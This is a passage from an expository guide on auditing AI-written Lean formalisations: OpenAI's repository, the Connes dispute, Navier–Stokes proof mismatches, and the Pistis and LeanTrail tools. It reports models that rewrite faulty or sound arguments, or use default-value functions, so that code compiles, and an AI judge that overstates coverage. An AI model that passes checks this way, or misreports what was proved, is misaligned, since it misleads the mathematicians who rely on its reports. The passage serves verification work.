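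Challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in need particular care. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge that asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, in the hope that the solver will supply "true" or "false". The solver can instead supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step, and Comparator would accept this.

### The audit surface

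Once a proof has passed these checks, the auditor must read only the audit surface of the Lean code. To find it, the auditor looks up the definition of each term in the formal statement, then of each term in those definitions, and continues until only mathlib's terms are left. The auditor can skip the lemmas and tactics.

In OpenAI's August repository, the proofs are 379 times as large as the statements, so a person needs to read about 0.26% of the code. The statements range from 1,117 bytes, about the length of a paragraph, for the one on non-sofic groups to 10,839 bytes for the one on the closest vector problem. Kallel and El Louadi, who made these measurements, think the right reader could read the 223 lines on Connes's rigidity conjecture in an afternoon.

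These files use 218 local definitions to state 38 theorems, which makes them harder to read than their length suggests. The file on spherical codes has 60 definitions for four theorems, and the one on the closest vector problem has 40 for four. The files on multicolour Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups have only three definitions each.

Anyone can repeat Kallel and El Louadi's count of bytes and definitions on the public repository. The count takes no mathematical expertise, which matters because Kallel is a management consultant and El Louadi works at a management institute. In other reviews of the repository, Sienicki and Sienicki also found a count of zero `sorry`s in the metadata, and noze also found twelve main results and the status "agent-reviewed". Neither recounted the local definitions.

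A definition from mathlib costs an auditor little because many people have read it, and because mathlib contains many theorems about it that would probably have failed if it were wrong. A local definition has had neither test. The Connes statement has 22 of them. It concerns groups with two properties:

- A group is ICC (it has infinite conjugacy classes) if it is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates.
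- A group has Kazhdan's property (T) if every unitary representation that has almost-fixed unit vectors also has a non-zero vector that the whole group fixes. "Almost-fixed" means that, for any finite set of group elements, some unit vector moves as little as one likes.

Connes conjectured that if two such groups have isomorphic group von Neumann algebras (algebras of operators built from the groups), then the groups are isomorphic. OpenAI's file has its own definitions of both properties, of the group von Neumann algebra and of the relevant kind of isomorphism. An auditor has to compare each definition with the literature, so she needs to know operator algebras and Lean, and few people know both.

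Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if that makes the statement files longer. This seems right, though mathlib does not cover every specialised notion, so some definitions will have to be local. They also point out that a referee who reads a proof line by line checks in passing whether the statement makes sense, because she has to understand the objects to follow the argument. When a kernel checks the lines instead, nobody checks whether the statement makes sense unless they are assigned to do it.

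### Reading the statement

LambdaClass's *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* advises readers to identify the parameters in curly braces, then the hypotheses, then the conclusion after the final colon, and to restate the theorem in plain English. Some of Lean's conventions can mislead a mathematician who is doing this. On the natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0.

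The guide also warns that the kernel does not check whether anything satisfies the hypotheses. Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem no_such_number (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 := by omega
```

A theorem that assumes a natural number is less than zero is vacuously true, because no such number exists. In a research-level statement, several hypotheses that look harmless separately might contradict one another when combined. The auditor can rule this out by finding one example that satisfies all the hypotheses.

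Problems like this are common in machine-checked files. An audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, according to 梦晨's article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (2026). The findings included counterexamples, vacuous theorems and unsound axioms, all of which had passed the mechanical checks.

### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways in which a formal statement can differ from the intended one. They take two from Flyspeck, the project that formalised Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the other four from OpenAI's August repository. The list is useful for checking statements, but it leaves out vacuous hypotheses, and they have not tested it on a large collection of theorems.

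**Quantifier order.** Write δ(V, r) for the density of a sphere packing V inside a ball of radius r. The Kepler conjecture is that no packing has a density above π/√18, about 74%. In a finite ball, the bound needs an error term that shrinks as the ball grows. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 note by Scharf, who observed that Hales had proved

$$
\forall V\;\exists c\;\forall r\ge 1:\quad \delta(V,r)\le \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}}+\frac{c}{r},
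$$

whereas the intended statement was

$$
\exists c\;\forall V\;\forall r\ge 1:\quad \delta(V,r)\le \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}}+\frac{c}{r}.
$$

The version that Hales proved allows each packing to have its own constant c, while the intended version requires one constant that works for all packings. Swapping the order of quantifiers like this can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

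The Kepler conjecture still follows despite the swap. If we fix a packing and let r grow, c/r goes to zero whatever c is, so the limiting density is at most π/√18. The intended version would also give a single radius beyond which no packing exceeds the bound by more than, say, 1%. An auditor who finds a mismatch should therefore work out which consequences of the theorem are lost before calling it an error.

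**Reformulated target.** Authors sometimes deliberately prove a different statement that is easier to formalise. Hales, for example, proved a bound for finite containers instead of formalising density as a limit. He was open about this, and the limit we have just taken recovers the usual statement. But we took that limit outside the proof assistant, so a person has to check it. With a less familiar theorem, the equivalence might need a separate proof.

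Suppose a file includes its own definition of a prime as a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself. This definition makes 1 a prime. The theorem that every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor then becomes trivial, because 1 divides everything. A reader who knows what a prime is may skim the definition and miss the problem because the wording sounds right.

A formal statement may cover fewer cases than the informal one. Lean avoids paradoxes like that of the set of all sets by sorting types into levels called universes. OpenAI's definition of property (T) considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group, while the usual definition has no such restriction. Kallel and El Louadi leave experts to decide whether this matters.

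For countable groups, restricting the definition to Hilbert spaces in one universe does not change which groups satisfy it. Suppose that a representation on a very large Hilbert space has almost-fixed vectors but no non-zero fixed vector. A countable group has only countably many finite subsets, so we can choose countably many vectors that show the almost-fixed property. These vectors and their images under the group span a subspace whose closure is either finite-dimensional or a copy of ℓ², the space of square-summable sequences. This closure has no non-zero fixed vector, since the larger space has none. Every universe contains a copy of such a space, so the group also fails the restricted definition.

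A **hypothesis is met only by construction** when an object satisfies every formal condition in a theorem but is not the object that people care about. Kallel and El Louadi put the Connes dispute in this category, but OpenAI's first theorem on Yang–Mills theory seems a better example. A theory existed that met the formal conditions, but they were too weak to show that it was Yang–Mills theory.

**Substituted encoding.** The meaning of a theorem about computation depends on how its formal statement represents machines and inputs. For example, the standard algorithm for deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target has a running time that grows with the target's value. That time can be exponential in the length of the input if the numbers are written in ordinary digits, but it is polynomial if they are written in tally marks, because the input is much longer. OpenAI's hardness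 theorem for the closest vector problem uses its own Turing machines and its own definition of NP, so an auditor has to check how these represent machines and inputs.

Sienicki and Sienicki report that a later paper by Song proves a stronger hardness result for the same problem, raising the approximation factor from $n^{1/400}$ to $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$. If Song's definitions match OpenAI's and Song's proof is correct, OpenAI's weaker theorem follows without relying on OpenAI's proof.

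### The Connes dispute

OpenAI claimed to have refuted Connes's conjecture with an infinite family of ICC groups with property (T), no two of them isomorphic, that all have the same group von Neumann algebra. The next day, J. L. Nielsen said in a paper that the counterexample failed. According to 梦晨, Nielsen had traced 37,000 lines of Lean code and concluded that one of the groups neither was ICC nor had property (T).

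According to Kallel and El Louadi, a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Others noticed that its text looked machine-generated and that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right, but as far as Kallel and El Louadi could find, by 28 August no specialist had read the 223-line statement and publicly explained what it meant.

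One of Nielsen's objections was that the lemmas behind the ICC condition concern a transformed version of the group, not the original group with its central element. A central element commutes with everything, so its only conjugate is itself, and a group with a central element other than the identity is therefore not ICC.

However, Kallel and El Louadi found that the formal theorem explicitly includes the ICC condition, with the standard definition. If the lemmas had covered only part of the group, the kernel would have rejected the step that applied them to the whole group. The group in the Lean code might differ from the one in the manuscript, but the conjecture would still be false, because any two groups with the required properties refute it. The objection holds against the formal theorem only if one of the definitions is wrong or the kernel has a bug.

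Nielsen also formalised his objections in Lean without using `sorry`. Unless Lean is inconsistent, its kernel cannot correctly accept proofs that the same group is and is not ICC under the same definition. At least one of the two developments must therefore be about something other than what its author says. A refutation of a formal theorem should import the published file and prove the contradiction about the group defined there. Such a proof would expose a flaw in Lean, and if it cannot be given, the objection must be about the definitions or the prose.

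The critique was still circulating on 13 September, when theHigherGeometer (2026) posted its abstract on Mathstodon, including the claim that the conjecture "remains open". By then there was good evidence against that claim. Shuoxing Zhou had independently constructed, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a pair of non-isomorphic groups that refutes the conjecture. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026) also gives such a pair and accepts that OpenAI's construction produces an infinite family. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes Levent Alpöge's claim that Claude Fable had solved the problem within a day, without internet access and apparently by a different argument from OpenAI's.

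Sienicki and Sienicki concluded on 10 September that the conjecture is false. They add that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger result, the infinite family, and that the reviews they collected included only one assessment of that chapter, which was favourable. MathWorld accepts the infinite family and notes that it also answers Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra. A single pair would not answer it. So the conjecture is very probably false, but the answer to Popa's question still depends mainly on OpenAI's formal proof and the 22 definitions in its statement.

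### Whether a machine could check the meaning

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that formal verification can only establish relations between formal objects. He was writing about software, where a proof can connect a program to its specification but cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave. Kallel and El Louadi apply his argument to mathematics, where they say a computer could only compare the formal statement with another formal version of the question, which someone would also have to check.

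This rules out a certificate of meaning that involves no human judgement, but machines can still provide strong evidence about meaning.

The simplest evidence comes from test cases. An auditor who is unsure about a definition of `Even` can ask Lean to prove that it gives the right answers:

```lean
example : Even 4 := by decide
example : ¬ Even 3 := by decide
```

The faulty definition from the first section makes every number even, so the second test would fail. The same method works for more advanced definitions. With a correct definition of ICC, a mathematician should be able to prove that the free group on two generators is ICC and that the integers are not. With a correct definition of property (T), the integers should not have the property and the group of 3 × 3 integer matrices with determinant 1 should. Proving the result for the matrix group in Lean would be a substantial project.

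A proof that two definitions are equivalent is stronger evidence, because it covers every case. An auditor can prove that a local definition agrees with mathlib's, or with one that another team wrote separately. An auditor could also turn the argument about countable groups and universes into such a theorem in Lean, so that nobody would have to repeat it for later results that use the same definition.

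People still have to make the final judgements, as Fetzer's argument implies, but it is much easier to agree that 4 is even and 3 is not than to certify a page of Lean. The gap is also narrower in mathematics than in Fetzer's case. Connes's conjecture already has precise definitions in the literature, so the auditor compares two exact texts, whereas the behaviour of a physical machine has to be established by observation.

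Test cases reveal only the errors that someone thought to look for. The faulty definition of a prime gives the right answer for every number from 2 upwards and fails only at 1. Proofs of equivalence have a similar weakness if the same model wrote both definitions, since both may contain the same mistake. A specialist who had no part in writing the statement should therefore choose the tests and include the borderline cases.

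## Matching the written argument to the formal proof

An auditor who has read the formal statement and run the proof through two kernels has good reason to believe the theorem, but does not yet know whether the accompanying paper is right. Mathematicians learn from the paper, borrow its lemmas and try its method on other problems, so an error there can spread even if the theorem is true. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it could help the field after serious rewriting. Whoever rewrites it will want to know whether the kernel checked the paper's argument or a different one.

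### Proof irrelevance

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. This principle is called proof irrelevance, and it takes one line to state:

```lean
example (p : Prop) (h₁ h₂ : p) : h₁ = h₂ := rfl
```

Here `h₁` and `h₂` are any two proofs of p, and `rfl` proves that they are equal by definition. This makes sense for a library, because later theorems need only the fact that p holds. But it also means that a mathematician can't learn from a successful check which argument the proof used. For example, Lean treats the original proof of `sum_even` from the first section as equal to a shorter one, `hm.add hn`, which cites a mathlib theorem and never mentions the numbers a and b.

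Whether a formal proof follows the written one is therefore a separate question. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls a formal proof faithful if each step corresponds to a particular sentence of the written proof, in the same order and under the same assumptions.

### How a wrong proof becomes a correct one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show the problem with a school exercise. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and the written proof says that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so

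$$
p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2 \ge 0
$$

because both factors are nonnegative. This is wrong twice over. At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the product is −1, so the factorisation is false, and the factor x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. A user gave this argument to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for it as a Lean proof that compiles. The chatbot found the correct multiplicities and returned a correct proof. A proof of that kind looks like this:

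```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg _)
```

The repair removed the only evidence that the prose contained a false factorisation. A faithful translation would have put that factorisation in the line that defines `h`. The tactic `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, would have failed there with an error message showing the exact mistake.

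Models depart from the written proof because of how people run them. The usual procedure gives the model a formal statement, with a written proof only as a guide, and the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains a real error, a faithful translation can never pass, so the model can succeed only by departing from it. Training that rewards compilation also encourages such departures.

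A model may also replace an argument that had nothing wrong with it. Bastounis and colleagues asked for a Lean version of a proof that tr(A²) ≥ 0 for every real symmetric matrix A. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, where the trace is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The Lean proof skipped the change of basis and used symmetry directly:

$$
\operatorname{tr}(A^2)=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}a_{ji}=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2\ge 0 .
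$$

This is arguably the better proof. Still, an auditor who wanted to know whether the diagonalisation was sound would learn nothing from it.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI describes the contents of its repository as Lean formalisations of the results in the Navier–Stokes and Euler papers. Bastounis and colleagues compared two passages of the Navier–Stokes paper with the code and found that neither matched it.

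The first is Lemma 8.6, in a part of the paper that corrects an approximate flow. It concerns functions on a two-dimensional torus, that is, functions of y₁ and y₂ that repeat with period 1 in each direction. Let v = (√2 − 1, 1), and let N be the derivative in the direction v:

$$
N=(\sqrt2-1)\,\partial_{y_1}+\partial_{y_2}.
$$

For a smooth function F with mean zero, N⁻¹F is the solution φ of Nφ = F that also has mean zero. The lemma bounds the derivatives of the solution by the derivatives of F. Write ‖G‖ with the subscript Cʳ for the largest absolute value that any partial derivative of G up to order r takes. The two versions are

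$$
\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},
\qquad
\text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}} .
$$

Both numbers come from a Fourier series. Write F as a sum of waves exp(2πi k·y), one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂) other than (0, 0). Applying N multiplies the coefficient of each wave by 2πi(v·k), so solving the equation means dividing by that number. It is never zero, because √2 is irrational, but it can be small, and the paper uses the bound

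$$
\frac{1}{|v\cdot k|}\le C(1+|k|).
$$

So the division costs at most one power of |k|. Taking m derivatives of the solution costs another m powers. In return, if F has s bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)⁻ˢ. Altogether,

$$
\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\;\le\; C\,\|F\|_{C^s}\sum_{k\ne 0}(1+|k|)^{\,m+1-s}.
$$

The number of integer pairs at distance about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the sum behaves like the sum of $r^{m+2-s}$ over r = 1, 2, 3, …. With s = m + 3 this is the harmonic series, which diverges, but with s = m + 4 the terms are 1/r² and the series converges. The paper therefore uses the fewest derivatives for which this argument works.

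The Lean proof handles the coefficients in two stages. It first requires control of m + 1 powers of |k|, then applies an auxiliary result that uses four more derivatives to get a convergent series with exponent −4, for a total of m + 5. In two dimensions, three additional derivatives would have been enough, so the fourth seems to come from reusing a convenient lemma. The related estimates elsewhere in the code also need m + 5 derivatives.

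The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F and gives the same conclusion. Someone who cited Lemma 8.6 in another paper for a function with only m + 4 controlled derivatives could not rely on the Lean code. However, the derivation above proves the paper's version, so this mismatch does not reveal an error in the paper.

The second passage is in the final part of the argument, where the paper shows that two solutions of the constructed problem must coincide. Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. The proof looks at a ball whose radius is proportional to R, using a smooth cutoff φ_R that is 1 near the centre and 0 far away, and sets χ_R = φ_R⁸. It needs to bound the "pressure flux", the integral of π w·∇χ_R, using two measures of the size of w:

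$$
A_R=\Big(\int \chi_R|\nabla w|^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad B_R=\|\varphi_R^4\,w\|_{L^6}.
$$

The paper and the Lean code bound the absolute value of the flux, respectively, by

$$
\frac{C_T}{R}\Big[(B_R+1)B_R^{1/2}+R^{-3/4}B_R^{3/4}\Big]
$$

and

$$
C_T\Big[(B_R^{1/2}+1)\Big(\frac{A_R}{R}+\frac1{R^2}\Big)+R^{-7/4}B_R^{3/4}\Big].
$$

The last terms agree, and the others differ because the proofs do. Both proofs recover the pressure from the velocities with Riesz transforms, operators defined through the Fourier transform. The paper moves the cutoff φ_R⁴ inside these operators and cites a known theorem that they are bounded on L^{3/2}. The Lean proof splits the cutoff differently and needs only that the operators are bounded on L², which follows easily from their definition. To work in L², it uses a Sobolev inequality, which controls the size of a function by the size of its gradient, and this brings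 A_R into the bound. This route avoids formalising the theorem that the paper cites, which may be why the model used it. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time and the paper's holds at almost every time.

Bastounis and colleagues point out that neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper bounds B_R in terms of A_R, but removing A_R from the Lean estimate would need a bound in the opposite direction. That does not settle whether the lemma survives the change. The same Sobolev inequality gives B_R ≤ C(A_R + 1/R), and substituting this into either bound gives at most a constant times

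$$
\frac{(1+A_R)^{3/2}}{R}.
$$

In a standard energy argument, viscosity contributes a term proportional to A_R² on the other side. Because 3/2 is less than 2, that term absorbs the flux for large R, apart from a remainder that vanishes as R grows. Either bound would probably be enough.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy. In both passages, the code has a recognisable counterpart to the paper's estimate, so the differences look more like local substitutions within a shared outline than two distinct proofs, though two passages are a small part of 166 pages.

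The mismatch does not affect the main theorem, because the kernel checked a complete proof of it. But it does remove a reason to trust the paper's intermediate results without refereeing them. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They also expect substantial mismatches in the companion paper on the Euler equations, but they base this prediction on a preliminary look and invite others to test it.

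According to Deutschlandfunk Nova, the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the discrepancy. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in a little over three minutes when the team told it which passage worried them. The team practically asked for a discrepancy in its prompts, so it had to check the answers by hand, which it did. Even so, an auditor with a particular lemma in mind can get a useful first comparison very quickly.

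### What the undecidability theorem implies

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their argument uses a textbook passage with a hidden assumption. Take a computable list of all polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x_k. For a given e, the textbook defines n_e as the least natural number n for which

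$$
p_e(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0
$$

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then sets r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1. The identity is trivial, but the passage makes sense only if n_e exists. A faithful translator should refuse to translate it otherwise.

The theorem is that for k ≥ 9 no algorithm can decide, for every e, whether n_e exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem (a device that determines whether any given program eventually stops). The proof turns any program into a polynomial in nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. For that polynomial, n_e exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. With the oracle, an algorithm could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program halts on all of them, the search never ends.

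Definitions with more alternating layers of "for all" and "there exists" produce harder versions. Bastounis and colleagues measure the difficulty by the Solvability Complexity Index, the smallest number of nested limits an algorithm needs to reach the right answer. The halting problem has index 1, since one can run the program for longer and longer and change the answer from "no" to "yes" if it stops. The versions with l alternating quantifiers have index l, for every l ≥ 2. A translator that had to handle all of them would face a problem of infinite index, which is the precise meaning of "harder than any computational problem".

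The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on any particular paper, because undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions and an auditor has one paper with finitely many definitions. A competent author who defines n_e will also prove that it exists, and the translator can translate that proof for Lean to check. If the author gives no such proof, the translator can report that the definition lacks a justification, as a good referee would. The theorem excludes this answer because it requires the translator always to produce either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists. Proving theorems is also undecidable in general, but the provers of 2026 have done well.

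Models get past such definitions by using functions that return a default value when the object doesn't exist. Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. It always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so n_e does not exist. A model can still define n_e in Lean with `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then n_e = 0 and r_e = 1, and `ring` proves the identity. An auditor can search for `sInf` and similar functions and check whether the written argument relies on the object existing. `Nat.find` also returns the least number with a given property, but it requires a proof that such a number exists.

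### Translating the formal proof back

It seems natural to check the match by asking a model to translate the Lean proof back into prose and comparing the result with the paper. For the cubic, an accurate translation would contain the factorisation (x + 1)(x − 1)², and a reader would immediately see that the square is on the wrong factor in the paper.

But Bastounis and colleagues observe that this replaces one question of faithfulness with two: whether the new prose follows the Lean code, and whether its reasoning is the same as the paper's. The kernel checks neither, so someone has to check both. A model that is given the paper may reproduce the paper's argument, including the error, and where the Lean code calls an automatic tactic, the model has to guess at the reasoning inside it. An auditor can reduce the risk of copying by having a model that has not seen the paper do the translation.

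The publisher could also replace the original manuscript with the back-translation. Then only the match between the new prose and the code needs checking, although such prose may be hard to read (discussed in a later section).

### Matching sentence by sentence

Mao and colleagues built Pistis, a system that makes matching the written argument to the formal proof part of the formalisation. They tested it on the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, using Lean statements in System E, a set of axioms designed to model Euclid's reasoning with diagrams.

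In Proposition 6 of Book I, Euclid proves that if the angles at B and C in a triangle ABC are equal, then AB = AC. He argues by contradiction. If the sides are unequal, one is greater, say AB. He marks D on AB so that DB = AC, and joins DC. Two sides of triangle DBC and the angle between them then equal those of triangle ACB, so the triangles are equal by Proposition 4. But DBC is only part of ACB, so they cannot be equal.

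The paper compares three Lean proofs of this. One places the triangle on its own mirror image and finishes in a few lines. It is valid but contains none of Euclid's steps. Another comes from LeanEuclid, an earlier project that also aimed at faithful proofs. It follows Euclid's contradiction but works through both cases, AB > AC and AC > AB, where Euclid treats only one. Several of Euclid's sentences have no counterpart in the Lean proof because a single call to `euclid_finish`, a tactic that passes the problem to an automatic solver, covers them all.

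The Pistis version has one named step for each sentence that asserts something. For example, the sentence "Let AB be greater" becomes `step2`, the claim that the distance from a to b exceeds the distance from a to c. The Lean file keeps Euclid's words next to the formal claim, so a reader can compare the two.

Euclid never explains why he may assume that AB is the greater side. Pistis makes the assumption explicit with Lean's `wlog` ("without loss of generality") tactic and proves the symmetry that justifies it. If the symmetry had been false, that step would have failed.

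Pistis requires five conditions of a faithful proof, in addition to the usual one that the proof compiles without `sorry`:

| Condition | What it requires | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The segments of prose, joined in order, make up the whole written proof | A script |
| Atomicity | Each segment makes one assertion, with its assumptions listed separately | An expert reader |
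| Atomic faithfulness | The formal version of each assertion and assumption means what the prose means | An expert reader |
| Order | The formal steps come in the same order as the sentences | A script |
| Citation | Each proposition that a sentence cites appears in the formal proof before that sentence's step | A script |

The work has two stages. In the map stage, a language model splits the prose into segments and writes a formal claim for each, leaving every proof as `sorry`. The expert reader sends the claims back until they are right, and the system then locks them. In the fill stage, the model proves the steps in order, using only the hypotheses and earlier steps. It first gives an automatic solver 30 seconds. If the solver fails, the model proposes smaller lemmas and tries again on those. It cannot skip ahead to a later step or edit the locked claims, so it cannot repair an argument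 by changing what a sentence means.

Applied to the cubic, this procedure would make the false factorisation a fixed step that nobody can prove. When attempts to prove a step fail, Pistis checks whether the step is false by trying to prove its negation or find a counterexample. An AI-written proof of Proposition 5, on isosceles triangles, claimed that the angle CBD below the base was a right angle. That angle is always obtuse, because the base angle next to it is acute, and Pistis proved in Lean that the claim was false.

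The system also marked 52 gaps in the *Elements*. Of these, 33 were assumptions that automatic tactics could not derive from what came before, out of 311 assumptions in 92 proofs. Two were wrong citations in the English edition. One cites Proposition 9, on bisecting an angle, where the text bisects a line. The other 17 were gaps in the reasoning. For instance, Proposition 35 of Book III is about two lines that cross inside a circle, and Euclid covers the cases where both or neither pass through the centre but omits the case where only one does. The counts depend on the solver, since a stronger one would derive more of the assumptions, and on judgement, since readers disagree about what counts as a gap. But they show that proofs people have read for two thousand years can still contain steps that block a faithful translation.

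Fourteen researchers and students who knew Lean compared Pistis proofs with LeanEuclid's on 30 propositions, without knowing which was which. In 127 reviews, Pistis scored 4.52 out of 5 for how well its steps followed Euclid, and LeanEuclid scored 3.68. The reviewers preferred Pistis in 73.2% of comparisons when judging how well the proof represented the textbook, and in 62.2% when judging overall. This is decent evidence that the method improves on LeanEuclid, an earlier attempt at the same goal, though Mao and colleagues do not claim that the proofs are perfectly faithful.

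They call the five conditions necessary but not sufficient, and a proof could indeed meet them and still depart from the source. The citation condition requires a cited proposition to appear earlier in the proof, but doesn't require the step to use it. The model may also use any argument within a step. For example, a Lean version of the trace proof could include the diagonalisation as a step but prove the conclusion by symmetry instead.

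Scale is a bigger obstacle, because an expert has to approve every claim. Euclid's proofs run to a dozen or so sentences that each make one claim, but a sentence in a research paper may compress a page of estimates. Nobody has yet shown that the method works outside geometry. For a 166-page paper, it would make sense to start with the lemmas that other people are likely to use.

### Matching lemma by lemma

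A less laborious method is to check which of a paper's stated results have a proved counterpart in the code. Experience suggests caution in using AI models for this comparison. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a member of the Lean community who examined one of the books. The project reported 56% of its target statements as formalised, but he could not find one without a fatal error.

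*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, which limits what a language model decides. An ordinary program extracts the definitions, lemmas and theorems from the paper's source. For each one, it ranks the Lean declarations by similarity of text and names and keeps the 20 best candidates. The model, which is given only the statements, then judges whether any candidate states the same result, states it with a material difference, or does neither. Another program follows the dependencies of each declaration to find any hidden `sorry`, and the model never receives the outcome. A mistake by the model can therefore misreport what a declaration says, but it cannot make an unproved declaration count as proved.

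Fixed rules combine the answers into one of five states. If the project has a blueprint, which is a prose plan linked to the formal code, the rules use that too.

| State | When LeanTrail assigns it |
|---|---|
| Formalized | An equivalent Lean statement exists and its proof is complete |
| Statement only | An equivalent Lean statement exists, but its proof is incomplete or unconfirmed |
| Partial | The closest match differs from the paper in a way that matters |
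| Blueprint only | The plan contains the result, but the Lean code does not |
| Missing | Neither contains it |

APAP, a project on sets of integers that contain no three evenly spaced members, shows why a single percentage would hide too much. The paper's Lemma 7 has an equivalent Lean statement, but its proof depends on a `sorry` elsewhere, so its state is "Statement only". Proposition 19 exists only in the blueprint. Theorem 1 is "Partial" because of the order of its quantifiers. It says roughly that such a set A, chosen from the numbers 1 to N, has at most

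$$
N\exp\!\big(-c\,(\log N)^{\beta}\big)
$$

members, where β is a fixed positive number and c is a positive constant that does not depend on A or N. The Lean version chooses c after A and N. For any set smaller than the full range one can then make c small enough for the bound to hold, so the Lean theorem has almost no content.

Venturim and colleagues compared the states LeanTrail assigned to 98 items from three projects with the consensus of two annotators. The states matched for 91.8% of items with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. Fifty of the items were missing from the code, and LeanTrail almost never got those wrong. On the other 48, where the comparison is harder, it was right about five-sixths of the time.

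Of the two judges, Gemini overstated coverage for 4.4% of items and understated it for 3.7%, and 17.9% of the results it labelled "Formalized" were not. GPT-6 Sol's errors were all understatements. It downgraded faithful statements to "Partial" over differences that the annotators considered immaterial, such as a rounded threshold, so it identified only 52.4% of the formalised results, against 85.7% for Gemini. These last two percentages are rough because only seven items were truly formalised. GPT-6 Sol's errors are much safer for an audit, because a false alarm only takes some of a reader's time, whereas a reader may never look again at a result wrongly labelled "Formalized".

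LeanTrail would probably flag OpenAI's Lemma 8.6 as "Partial", because the Lean version needs an extra derivative. It could easily miss the pressure-flux bound, which is an equation inside a proof and not a result with its own heading. It would miss the trace example, because it compares only the statements of results, not their proofs.

The auditor is still in a much better position. If every lemma in a paper has an equivalent statement with a complete formal proof, every lemma is true, even if its written proof contains an error. Such an error can make the explanation of that lemma wrong, but it doesn't invalidate the results that depend on the lemma. The auditor can therefore read the written proofs in any order and spend her time on the ones whose method people want to reuse.

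## Mapping the structure of a long proof

To choose which lemmas to read, an auditor needs to see how they depend on each other. A dependency graph shows this with a node for each definition and result, and an arrow from each node to those it uses. For a formal proof, a program can draw the graph without guesswork, because a proof term names every lemma and definition it relies on.

### A graph of twelve declarations

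Suppose a model has written a small Lean development about exam timetables. Two exams clash if some student takes both, and clashing exams need different time slots. The main theorem, `slot_bound`, is that if no exam clashes with more than d others, d + 1 slots are enough. The table lists the arrows that leave each node.

| Declaration | Content | Definition or statement uses | Proof also uses |
|---|---|---|---|
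| `Exams` (definition) | A finite set of exams and a list of the pairs that clash | | |
| `clashes` (definition) | The exams that clash with a given one | `Exams` | |
| `maxClashes` (definition) | The largest number of clashes any exam has | `Exams`, `clashes` | |
| `IsValid` (definition) | Clashing exams are in different slots | `Exams` | |
| `exists_valid` (theorem) | Some number of slots allows a valid timetable | `Exams`, `IsValid` | |
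| `minSlots` (definition) | The least such number | `Exams`, `IsValid`, `exists_valid` | |
| `greedy` (definition) | Take the exams in order and put each in the first slot without a clash | `Exams`, `clashes` | |
| `greedy_valid` (theorem) | The greedy timetable is valid | `Exams`, `IsValid`, `greedy` | `clashes` |
| `greedy_bound` (theorem) | It needs at most `maxClashes` + 1 slots | `Exams`, `maxClashes`, `greedy` | `clashes` |
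| `minSlots_le` (theorem) | If k slots are enough, `minSlots` is at most k | `Exams`, `IsValid`, `minSlots` | `exists_valid` |
| `minSlots_pos` (theorem) | If there are any exams, `minSlots` is at least 1 | `Exams`, `minSlots` | `IsValid` |
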